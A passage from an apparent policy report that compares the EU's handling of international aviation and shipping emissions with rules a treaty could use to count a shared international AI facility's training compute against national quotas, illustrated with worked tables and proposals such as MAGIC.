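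The proposal would also bring in many ships between 400 and 5,000 gross tonnage, a size range responsible for about 15 per cent of emissions from ships within the scope of the law. It would reserve 110 million allowances to help shipping companies pay for cleaner fuels and engines. Countries with many shipping companies relative to their population would keep receiving extra allowances until 2038. The Commission cites their administrative costs and investment needs, but the money presumably also makes the charge easier for their governments to accept.

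If IMO adopts a global charge, the Commission would have 18 months to report on how the charge and the EU's cap should fit together. It suggests letting ships hand in fewer allowances for emissions that IMO also prices.

### The July 2026 proposal for departing flights

The 2023 version of the EU law required the Commission to assess CORSIA by 1 July 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the ETS would probably expand from January 2027 to all flights leaving the EEA if CORSIA fell short of the Paris goals or covered less than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. CORSIA covered about 60 per cent of those emissions.

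On 17 July the Commission concluded that ICAO had not strengthened CORSIA enough, but it proposed a smaller expansion than first planned. Exame, citing the Financial Times, reports that the first plan covered all departures. Officials responsible for transport, industry and trade objected because they feared for European airlines and expected retaliation. The compromise was a limit of 5,000 kilometres.

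Accounts differ on where to measure the 5,000 kilometres from. S&P Global gives the distance from the EU's geographical centre, while other reports give it from Frankfurt. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) uses the geographical centre as shorthand, then defines the starting point as "the largest aerodrome in the geographical centre of the Union". Clifford Chance's *EU ETS Phase V* (2026) identifies that aerodrome as Frankfurt Airport.

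In every version, coverage depends on the destination's distance from a fixed point, not on the length of the flight. Lisbon to Dubai is about 6,100 kilometres, but it would be covered because Dubai is about 4,800 kilometres from Frankfurt. Dublin to Boston is only about 4,800 kilometres, but it would be exempt because Boston is about 5,900 from Frankfurt. The circle therefore includes Europe's rival hubs but excludes the countries best able to retaliate. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* lists Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as inside it, and the United States, India, Brazil, China and Japan as outside.

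Including the rival hubs would deal with one distortion. At present, a passenger flying from Milan to Singapore can change planes in Frankfurt or Istanbul, and airlines need allowances for the flight to Frankfurt but not for the flight to Istanbul. Under the proposal they would need allowances for both, though a direct flight from Milan to Singapore would still be exempt.

The wider scope would start in 2029 and last four years. According to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026), the draft would leave the present scope in place for 2027 and 2028. The Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032. If it judged the scheme a success, it would shrink the ETS back to roughly its present scope; otherwise, it might propose covering every departing flight. The ETS would cover arriving and departing business jets immediately.

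A recital in the Commission's text states that emissions from the newly covered flights "should not yet be included" in the EU's Paris pledge, nor count under its climate law, which contains the targets for 2040 and 2050. An airline flying from Paris to Dubai would have to hand in allowances for emissions that the EU did not count toward those targets or its pledge. Britain, by contrast, will count emissions without adding a charge.

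This reopens the accounting problem that the one-way rule once limited. When an airline buys a factory's allowance for a flight to Dubai, the factory emits a tonne less, which helps the EU meet its target, and the aircraft's extra tonne falls outside the target. The reverse could also happen. The Commission would raise the cap to match the new flights, and if airlines used fewer allowances than it added, factories could buy the rest and emit more tonnes that count towards the target. Projections of airline demand make the first case much more likely. In either case the carbon market's total would be correct, but the EU's progress towards its target would partly depend on who bought allowances from whom.

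### What ICAO and the airlines object to

ICAO called the expansion inconsistent with the purpose of CORSIA and warned of double charging and a fragmented system. To address double charging, the Commission would let airlines hand in fewer allowances to reflect what they spent on CORSIA credits. This deduction would be small. S&P Global says allowances traded above roughly 60 euros for much of 2026. If a flight to Dubai emitted 100 tonnes and also fell under CORSIA, the ETS would cost the airline 6,000 euros at that price. CORSIA would cost it about 200 dollars at the 2024 growth factor and late-2026 credit prices, so the deduction would be about three of the 100 allowances.

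Fragmentation is the stronger objection. ACI EUROPE, the European airports' association, argues in *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026) that a global industry needs a global solution, not a growing patchwork of regional measures. Every airline would have to work with two sets of rules, and other governments might add a third. But CORSIA is itself a patchwork, with about two-thirds of ICAO's members taking part in 2024. Airports and airlines say they want a stronger CORSIA, but the industry's record is mixed, since it lobbied for the looser baselines that ICAO adopted or considered between 2020 and 2022.

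IATA (2026) instead wants the EU to apply CORSIA alone to international flights, including those within the EEA. On the figures above, this would cut the charge per 100 tonnes from 6,000 euros to a few hundred dollars at most. The EU would also give up the emissions cap it has controlled since 2012.

Cost is a more serious concern in 2026 than it was when the EU first tried this. SWP (2026), a German policy institute, reports that the war in the Middle East had roughly doubled the price of kerosene and that Lufthansa had cut about 20,000 flights. SWP blames dependence on fossil fuel more than climate policy. That is a fair account of the crisis, but an extra charge would still add to airlines' costs. Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* notes that EU operators would pay more than competitors subject only to CORSIA. The charge on any one route would be the same for every airline, so Emirates would need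 as many allowances per tonne from Paris to Dubai as Air France. European airlines would pay more overall because more of their flights leave from Europe.

European aviation companies also expect a stronger backlash than in 2012. The circle makes that less likely for now by leaving out the longer routes, but the threat remains because of the 2032 review. American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead?* (2026) estimates that full coverage would cost American airlines at least 9 billion euros a year. Transport & Environment's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* estimates that the EU would forgo 4.2 billion euros in revenue from airlines of every nationality by leaving out the longer routes. The first figure looks high by comparison, so the two groups must be assuming very different prices or traffic.

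Transport & Environment makes the opposite complaint, that 47 per cent of European aviation would still be exempt. In *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, it accepts the plan as a first step and asks for all departures to be covered from 2028.

The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament and the member states can change it. They aim to agree in the first quarter of 2027. Under the 2023 law, however, the exemption for longer flights expires on 31 December 2026, so the aviation companies asked in June for it to continue during the negotiations. Airlines do not have to hand in allowances for 2027 until September 2028, so lawmakers could still restore the exemption before any airline had to pay.

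## Four ways of counting a shared facility's compute

Britain and the EU could add flights and voyages to caps they already had. Most proposals for limiting AI compute would cap the size of each training run instead of setting national totals, and several would let a jointly run body exceed the cap.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the clearest example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under the paper's plan, a consortium of governments would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs in their own jurisdictions and would check one another's enforcement. The consortium would work at one highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.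 The exemption is even plainer in a companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), which would allow no development above the limit "(except within MAGIC)". The consortium would also enforce the limit on everyone else.

### Who could train above the limit

A newer version is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working draft from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could train models above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to ensure that the models could not do much AI research by themselves. The project would hire companies to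 train its own models, in runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The draft sets no ceiling on the project's compute.

The project could also change the 10^27 threshold. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft does not list changing the threshold as one. Since the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, it could apparently change the threshold alone.

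*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, would set the same limits for every party, with no exemption for a joint body. It aims to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. Nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing one further, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. The article on training makes exceptions only for certain activities. A technical body could approve larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations or medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The proposal mentions a jointly monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt.

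*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves open who is responsible for a shared facility's compute. Despite its title, the cap is a per-run limit of 10^24 FLOP. The draft includes an international agency that would research very powerful AI, but no article settles whether the agency could exceed the limit. Each party must prohibit systems above the limit. Read literally, this means that a state would be breaking the treaty if the agency trained such a system on its territory, so the host would be responsible by default.

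Some joint projects do not involve compute limits. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool chips, researchers and data so that they can compete. The plan has no compute cap, so it has no rule for counting compute against one.

### Why the gap would be an exemption

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four set limits on a single new training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also limit the speed of a computing cluster, to 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second. None of these limits is a national quota.

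Runs that each obey such a limit can still add up to a large total, as the earlier example of twenty models showed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for some three thousand runs at the limit, none of which would need an exemption. Limits on speed have the same weakness. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP per second would perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and a limit on each cluster's speed would not stop its owner from building a second one.

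With limits like these, the gap is an exemption that lets a shared facility do something illegal elsewhere, since there is no total that could leave out its compute. This gap could be harder to see than the one for bunker fuels, because governments must report bunker fuel emissions as a memo item. Unless the treaty adds a duty to report, other governments might not know how much compute the facility had used.

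A state's reasons for moving work into the facility also depend on whether it faces a per-run limit or a quota. If the facility is exempt from a per-run limit, a state gains only by moving runs too large to do at home. Under a quota, moving even a small run frees some of the quota for other work, so a separate allowance for the facility would attract all kinds of work.

The closest these proposals come to a global cap is a limit on chip production. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a limit. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the governing council may limit the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. This would eventually restrict the world's compute, but the agreement does not divide the chips among countries. Forethought's shares divide votes and profits, not compute.

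National quotas for training compute are still hypothetical, but figures for existing chips show how small some of them might be. Abecassis and colleagues put AI computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. If negotiators divided a cap among these three groups in the same proportions, the six countries would get 5.7% of it. The EU plans to have five large AI centres by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips. Under a quota based on 2025 capacity, most of those chips could not be used for training.

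### Country limits in the 2025 export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips that combined country limits with separate authorisations, although it limited chips and not computation. It set no country limit for 18 close partners and largely shut out countries such as China and Russia. Every other country had a limit for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores 15,824 units, so the limit equalled about 50,000 H100s.

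Only chips sold under ordinary licences counted against a country's limit. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, and chips for data-centre companies that had passed an American security review did not count. A reviewed company from the United States or a close partner could put up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI capacity in any one of the limited countries. A reviewed company from elsewhere could install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027, more than six times the country's own limit. There was no cap on the combined total of the country limit and these authorisations.

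The authorisations worked like separate allowances on top of a quota. But the company holding each one, rather than the government of the country where the chips stood, had to answer for the chips, and it could lose its authorisation if it broke the conditions. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so the limits were never tested.

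### Four rules and one example

Suppose a treaty set a global cap and national quotas on compute, and several states shared a facility. There are four simple ways to count the compute the facility uses.

- **Host rule.** The state where the facility stands answers for all of it.
  host's charge = its use at home + the facility's use
- **Share rule.** Each member answers for a fixed share.
  member's charge = its use at home + its share × the facility's use
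- **Allowance inside the cap.** Negotiators set aside an allowance for the facility, then divide what is left.
  quota = the state's percentage × (cap − allowance)
- **Allowance on top of the cap.** Negotiators divide the whole cap among the states and grant the facility an allowance as well.
  permitted total = cap + allowance

The cap is again 100 units a year, and four states, A, B, C and D, this time have quotas of 40, 30, 20 and 10. Their shared facility uses 15 units, and its allowance under the last two rules is also 15. The states' shares in the facility are proportional to their quotas. The table shows how much compute each state can still use at home.

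| | A | B | C | D | Facility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host rule, A is host | 25 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| Host rule, D is host | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 105 |
| Share rule | 34 | 25.5 | 17 | 8.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Allowance inside the cap | 34 | 25.5 | 17 | 8.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Allowance on top | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 115 |

The host rule works if A is the host, although the whole shared facility then counts against A's quota. If D is the host, it exceeds its quota by 5 units even after switching off all its own machines. D could buy quota from the others if the treaty allowed trade. Without trade, no small or neutral state could host the facility and stay within its quota, and Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral host.

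With an allowance on top of the national quotas, the world uses 115 units even though every state keeps to its quota. The total is known, and a treaty could openly set its cap at 115 from the start, but it would be misleading for governments to keep describing the limit as 100.

The share rule counts 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 units against the four states' quotas. This leaves them with as much as an allowance inside the cap would, but only because their shares match their quotas. If each owned a quarter of the facility, 3.75 units would count against each quota and D would have only 6.25 left for itself.

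The two rules also affect outsiders differently. Suppose B does not join the facility, but the other three run it at 15 units. Under the share rule, B keeps all 30 of its units, and A, C and D count about 8.6, 4.3 and 2.1 units against their quotas. With an allowance inside the cap, B's quota falls to 25.5, so B loses 4.5 units to a facility it cannot use. An allowance inside the cap resembles the headroom in British budgets, except that the allowance is a set number for the facility, while headroom was based on a forecast.

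The facility might also use less than expected. If it uses 9 units, the share rule counts 9 against the members, and they can use the other 6 at home. Under either kind of allowance, those 6 units stay idle unless the treaty lets the facility sell or lend them. The EU faced the same choice over spare aviation allowances, which factories could not use until 2021. Banning such transfers would keep the total lower, but it would encourage the facility to use up its allowance before the year ended.

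### The rules applied to Forethought's project

In Forethought's draft, half of the project's compute would be on American territory and half on that of other founding members. The draft also sets out who would own the project, so we can apply the host and share rules to it. If it used 15 units:

| | Host rule | Share rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Other founding members | 7.5 | 2.25 |
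| Countries that agree to stop frontier training | 0 | 1.5 |
| Later investors, including companies | 0 | 3.45 |

The choice of rule would make little difference to the United States. The other founders' combined total would be more than three times as large under the host rule, and one of them could bear all of it, because the draft does not divide the second half evenly.

Under the share rule, some of the shares would belong to countries that had never joined the project, and those countries would lose quota because of it. Other shares would belong to companies, which have no quota, so the treaty would have to count a company's share against its home country or spread it among the members. Counting it against the home country would bring back the difficulty with airlines and ships, because a company can move its headquarters.

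Abecassis and colleagues suggest another basis for shares, borrowed from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Members would contribute money, chips, data or researchers in agreed amounts and receive access in proportion. That seems fair for dividing the benefits but awkward for dividing compute, because somebody would have to decide how many units to count against a country that sent forty researchers and no chips.

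### What inspectors would have to count

A shared facility's compute would be easy to measure. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments must register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, listing its location and the type and number of its chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Operators may also have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors can rerun some of the work to check. The register would provide most of the information needed to apply a host rule. Applying a share rule would require only the facility's meter readings and a list of its owners.

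The compute that states use at home is harder to measure, and every rule needs that figure. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but has matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch's catalogue of buildings covers only the largest centres, so a determined search would locate more. For now, a treaty could more easily assign most compute to the owner's country than to the country where the chips are. It could use one rule for national programmes and another for the shared facility, but it would then have to make sure that every centre fell under exactly one.

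The total also depends on the unit. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training in shorter formats, such as 8-bit, which on a literal reading would not count. Scher and colleagues use either the plain number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If a treaty let each government choose its own method, two governments could report different totals for identical jobs.

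Negotiators would also have to separate training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. A cap on training would leave inference uncounted. Most work is easy to classify, but developers increasingly use finished models to produce material for training new ones. If inspectors treated that as inference, the facility could do part of its training outside the limit. Governments had a similar opportunity to keep emissions out of their national totals when they divided fuel between domestic and international journeys.

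### If the facility triples every year

Now suppose the facility uses 15 units in the first year, 45 in the second and 135 in the third. The states cut their compute at home just enough to meet their quotas, and the allowances stay at 15. The table gives the world total in each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Who answers for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host rule, A is host | 100 | 105 | 195 | A |
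| Share rule | 100 | 100 | 135 | all four, by share |
| Allowance inside the cap | 100 | 130 | 220 | nobody |
| Allowance on top | 115 | 145 | 235 | nobody |

The large totals in the first two rows would probably never occur. Under the share rule, the members would have to give up 45 of their 100 units at home in the second year and all of them in the third. Their companies and ministries would complain long before that, and the members would stop the facility from growing or ask for a higher cap. Under the host rule, A would object first, because it would have nothing left at home in the second year.

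If a shared facility has its own allowance, growth within the allowance doesn't reduce its members' domestic quotas. Members could also vote to raise the allowance, much as governments in ICAO moved the CORSIA baseline. No state would lose anything by agreeing if the allowance were on top of the cap, but raising an allowance inside the cap would reduce everyone's quota, so some members would have a reason to vote against it.

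The share rule may even suit people who want a single international project. Hausenloy and colleagues want advanced AI development to happen in only one place. As a shared facility grows under the share rule, it uses up its members' quotas and their national programmes shrink, which is the aim of such a plan. An allowance on top of those quotas lets the shared project and the national programmes grow side by side.

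A fixed allowance would become too large even if the facility did not grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, as developers find better methods. To hold capability steady, a treaty would have to cut the cap from 100 units to about 33 in the second year and 11 in the third. A fixed allowance of 15 units would then exceed the whole cap. An allowance of 15 per cent of the cap would be safer, because it would fall to about 1.7 units in the third year.

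### If one state moves its own work into the pool

Growth might also come from a single member. Suppose we return to the first year, when every state uses its full quota. A moves 20 units of work from home to the shared facility, which now uses 35 units. A then fills any room this leaves in its quota with new work.

| | World total afterwards | Who is over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Host rule, A is host | 100 | nobody |
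| Host rule, B is host | 120 | B, by 20 |
| Share rule | 112 | B by 6, C by 4, D by 2 |
| Allowance inside the cap | 120 | the facility, by 20 |
| Allowance on top | 135 | the facility, by 20 |

A gains nothing by moving work to a facility it hosts, because the compute still counts toward A's total. If B is the host, all of A's work there counts toward B's total, so B needs the power to refuse it.

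The share rule is better than that, but it still counts most of A's use against its partners' quotas, much as splitting a restaurant bill in fixed proportions charges diners for each other's orders. A's own work at the facility adds 20 units to the total, but only 8 of them count against A's quota. A saves 20 units at home, so it has room for 12 units of new work, and the other three exceed their quotas by a combined 12 units.

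Under an allowance on top, A's national figure may mislead people even if A does no new work. It falls from 40 to 20 units while A trains the same models as before, and A could present the drop as restraint.

A treaty could deal with this by charging each member for the work it books and dividing only the common work by share:

member's charge = its use at home + its own jobs at the facility + its share × the common work

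In the example, A uses 14 units at home, books 20 at the facility and is assigned 6 of the 15 common units as its share. This totals 40, so A has no room for new work and the world total stays at 100. The operator would need to record who ordered each job, as computing centres commonly do to allocate machine time. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine a version of MAGIC with a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely, with MAGIC's staff monitoring what they used it for.

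Joint projects would be harder to divide. If researchers from A and C train a model together and only A's companies use it, each state can argue that the job belongs to the other. The simplest answer is to treat any job without a clear owner as common work, but that would give A a reason to add a researcher from C to every job it ran. The operator would need rules for what counts as a joint project, and someone other than A would have to apply them.

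An allowance can have an owner for its excess too. The treaty could leave the first 15 units outside the quotas and charge anything more to the members:

member's charge = its use at home + its share × (the facility's use − allowance)

With the facility's use at 35 units, this rule would assign the four states 8, 6, 4 and 2 of the 20 units above the allowance. They would then have a reason to monitor the facility's use, and A's partners would have a reason to ask whose jobs had taken it over the allowance.

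## Where the precedent fits pooled compute and where it does not

No government had to answer for emissions from bunker fuels, for five reasons. Governments left these emissions out of every national total. They asked ICAO and IMO to pursue reductions but gave neither agency a limit. They also made no rule for what would happen if the agencies failed. ICAO later set a baseline for airlines, but its member governments had the power to change it and did so. Fuel could also be reclassified between domestic and international use, which changed a country's total without changing what its ships and aircraft emitted.

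A compute treaty could repeat some of these steps, depending on how it counted the pooled facility's compute. The table shows which steps each of the four counting rules would repeat. The last column covers an exemption from a per-run limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues propose for their consortium, MAGIC.

| Step | Host rule | Share rule | Allowance inside the cap | Allowance on top of the cap | Exemption from a per-run limit |
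|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state answers for the compute | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The joint body has no limit | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Nothing follows if it fails | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Its members can move the limit | no | no | partly | yes | yes |
| Activity can cross the line | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly |

The host and share rules avoid most of the problem because they count the facility's compute against quotas that states already have, though some of a member's jobs can still count against its partners' quotas.

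A separate allowance deliberately does not count the facility's first 15 units against any state. This does not harm the accounts as long as the facility stays within the allowance. If it uses more, the treaty has the same gap as Kyoto's Article 2.2 unless it names the states that must make up the excess. Still, anyone can compare the allowance with a meter reading, and ICAO and IMO received no such number in 1997.

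The published proposals are closer to the climate precedent than an allowance would be, because neither MAGIC nor Forethought's project would have a ceiling on its own compute. In *Taking control*, Miotti also has MAGIC set and update the threshold that binds everyone else. The governments in ICAO were tempted to loosen a baseline that their own airlines had to meet. MAGIC's managers could instead tighten the threshold for others without slowing their own work. This would protect their monopoly, though a tight threshold may well be safer. Miotti does want the signatories to meet at least once a year to discuss changes.

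A compute treaty would also create new categories, and activity could move between them. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^23 FLOP for training existing models further, a tenth of their limit for new ones. People can already download many existing models, and inspectors can't stop them from using those models but might stop large modifications. A developer who wanted to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train an old model further would be over the first limit but under the second, and so would have a reason to describe the result as a new model.

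Repeating the five steps for pooled compute would create the same gap in accountability. It's less clear that doing so would raise the world's total compute, since leaving bunker fuels out of national totals probably explains only a modest part of aviation's growth.

### One operator, created by the treaty

Several reasons that governments gave for leaving bunker fuels unassigned don't apply to a pooled facility. Thousands of ships and aircraft belong to companies that can change flag, refuel elsewhere or move their head office, whereas a pooled facility has one operator and is owned by the states that would be accountable for it. New Zealand objected that governments had few tools to influence the emissions, but the members of a pooled facility could vote to switch machines off.

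The machines would also be hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a forecast that a single training run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That would take tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power stations. Only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making the chips. Belfield concedes that the case for such governance would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs instead of a single site, but even ten registered labs would be much easier to meter than a merchant fleet.

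The treaty would also create the facility that it limits, so its founders could write the limit, and the consequences of exceeding it, into the founding text. The climate conference could not instruct ICAO and IMO, which had founding treaties of their own. This is probably the biggest advantage that compute negotiators would have over those in Kyoto, but it lasts only until the facility opens. After that, the members would have staff, customers and half-finished projects to protect, much as governments had airlines to protect when they set CORSIA's baseline. Founders who used an existing organisation instead would not have this advantage.

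### Faster growth and the danger of a single run

Compute can grow far faster than fuel use, so delay would matter more. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, report that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year:

(1.5 × 10^9)^(1/14) ≈ 4.5

International aviation emissions took 34 years to grow 2.4-fold. At 4.5-fold a year, training compute grows that much in about seven months. A facility that expanded at this rate would go from 15 units to 100, the whole cap in the earlier examples, in about fifteen months. It might well expand more slowly, because the 4.5-fold figure is the historical rate for the largest single runs, by companies whose budgets were rising quickly. The forecast that Belfield cites implies growth of three- to fourfold a year between GPT-4 and 2030.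 Even at that rate, negotiators would have to move faster than ICAO, which took thirteen years after Kyoto to set its first climate goal.

Carbon and compute also differ in how they do harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a ship warms the climate as much as a tonne from a power station, so a limit on total emissions also limits the harm. With AI, the danger may lie in a single run. Suppose one unit in the examples is 10^26 FLOP, so the facility's 15 units are 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Its staff could spend them on 1,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP, each within the limit that Miotti proposes, or on one run 1,500 times that limit. In both cases the accounts would show 15 units used, which is within the cap.

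An allowance inside the cap could therefore be dangerous even with perfect accounting. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, for which compute is only a stand-in.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct with compute. Christoph recalls that the EU issued too many carbon permits at first and that prices crashed before regulators tightened the cap. Emissions under the cap have since fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Regulators could learn by trial and error because no single year's surplus did much harm. If one training run can cause a catastrophe, tightening the limit afterwards may not help. The comparison with carbon is closer for people who expect most of the harm to come from the widespread use of many ordinary systems.

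### Whether any facility should be exempt

Some advocates of a limit on training compute reject any exemption from it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, called for a ceiling that would fall over time, with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries".

A compute limit should apply to a consortium as it does to a single state. The limit makes sense only if nobody can be sure of training a system above it safely, and joint ownership does not make a run any safer. If training above the limit is safe, there is no reason to forbid a single state from doing it.

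It's also easier to persuade a government to give something up if every government has to. The two older treaties Miotti drew on in drafting a treaty on compute differ on this point. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, and many of its other members have resented this ever since.

Defenders of a consortium reply that the danger of a run depends on how people conduct it as well as on its size. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a system can gain abilities quickly during training, so testing it afterwards is too late. They want constant supervision and the means to abort a run at signs of danger, and they think this requires one central facility. MAGIC's staff would work on machines with no connection to the internet. They would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, expand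 slowly if they could prove these safe, and otherwise stop. The ban on everyone else would remove the pressure to hurry and let MAGIC choose safer designs even if they performed worse. Belfield likewise thinks that a joint project by the United States and its allies could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one led by big technology companies or a single state.

Most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually, as Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), and somebody has to do the research that would justify ending them.

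These replies make a good case for a careful joint project over a careless private one, but a weaker case for exempting anyone now, because they rely on proof that nobody can yet provide. Miotti wants companies to give positive evidence of safety before risky training but concedes that experts do not know how to produce it. MAGIC's researchers would have the same difficulty, and they would be assessing their own evidence, together with leaders whose governments had paid for the project.

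A treaty could avoid part of this dispute by giving the facility an allowance of 15 units a year but no exemption from the per-run limit that applies to everyone else. Small states would still gain if the limit was high enough for useful work, because they could train models there that were too big for their own quotas. This arrangement would not satisfy people who want a consortium to study systems more powerful than anyone else may build.

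### Safety audits in the same two agencies

Other writers on AI governance treat ICAO and IMO as models. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for enforcing agreed standards. States could then refuse imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries and withhold advanced chips from those countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the two agencies' monitoring of governments as an example and adds that some observers want inspections of large data centres. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the agencies' standards, investigations and audits but cautions that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

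ICAO sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each government supervises its aviation industry, and publishes the results. It leaves punishment to other governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards. IMO's audits have a similar effect, because ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that do not comply.

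Governments respect these audits but have resisted emission limits proposed in the same agencies. One likely reason is that enforcing a safety standard protects a state's own people. A US ban on an unsafe airline makes American passengers safer whatever other countries do. If the United States made airlines emit less, most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere, so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

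Safety standards also let the industry grow. An airline can double its flights and still meet them all, whereas an emissions cap would restrict the business until clean fuel became affordable. IMO's climate rules fit this pattern, with binding limits on new ships' emissions per tonne-mile but non-binding targets for total emissions. Safety failures are also easier to see, since a crash has a date, a place and an operator.

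Market access can't be the whole explanation, because governments can use it against emissions too. The EU does this for ships, but foreign opposition made it retreat on longer flights. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties were much more likely to achieve their aims if they had a trade component. That supports using market access in an AI treaty, but the EU's retreat suggests that it works best when other governments accept the purpose. ICAO may also get too much credit for safety. Trager and colleagues report that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together.

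The record suggests that states could agree more easily on how a pooled facility must train models than on how much compute it may use. Rules on security, testing and aborting a training run resemble safety standards, while a limit on total compute resembles an emissions cap, which members would have similar reasons to resist.

Certifying countries would also work badly for a pooled facility. ICAO audits governments but does not run an airline, whereas MAGIC would train models, set the threshold and enforce it on everyone else. If the facility were immune from its host's laws, as international organisations often are, there might be no national regulator to audit. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI, which excludes systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence. Governments could keep a facility they owned out of the scheme by calling its work sensitive.

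### Terms for a treaty

Each of the following terms would block one or more of the five steps for a facility with its own allowance, and each has a drawback. They deal only with accounting, so the treaty would still need a per-run limit. The example again uses a cap of 100 units that includes an allowance of 15.

1. A fixed number inside the cap. This gives the facility the limit that ICAO and IMO never received. A fixed percentage of the cap, published in FLOP each year, would be safer than a fixed amount. The cost falls partly on states outside the facility, whose quotas shrink, and unused compute would lie idle. Negotiators would also have to choose the number before anyone knew how much the facility needed. The EU's early carbon permits suggest that they would be too generous.

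2. Automatic charges to members if the facility exceeds its allowance. This settles who answers for the excess and supplies the fallback that Article 2.2 lacked. The treaty would deduct the excess from the members' quotas for the next year. If the facility had used 35 units, A would start with 26 units instead of 34. The deduction would have to happen without a vote, because the voters would be the states that pay. The drawback is that small states might not join, for fear of paying for jobs they never ordered. Members could also escape by leaving. Finke recommends letting them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A state that saw an excess coming could give notice in August and be gone before the new quotas applied in January, so the charge would have to survive withdrawal.

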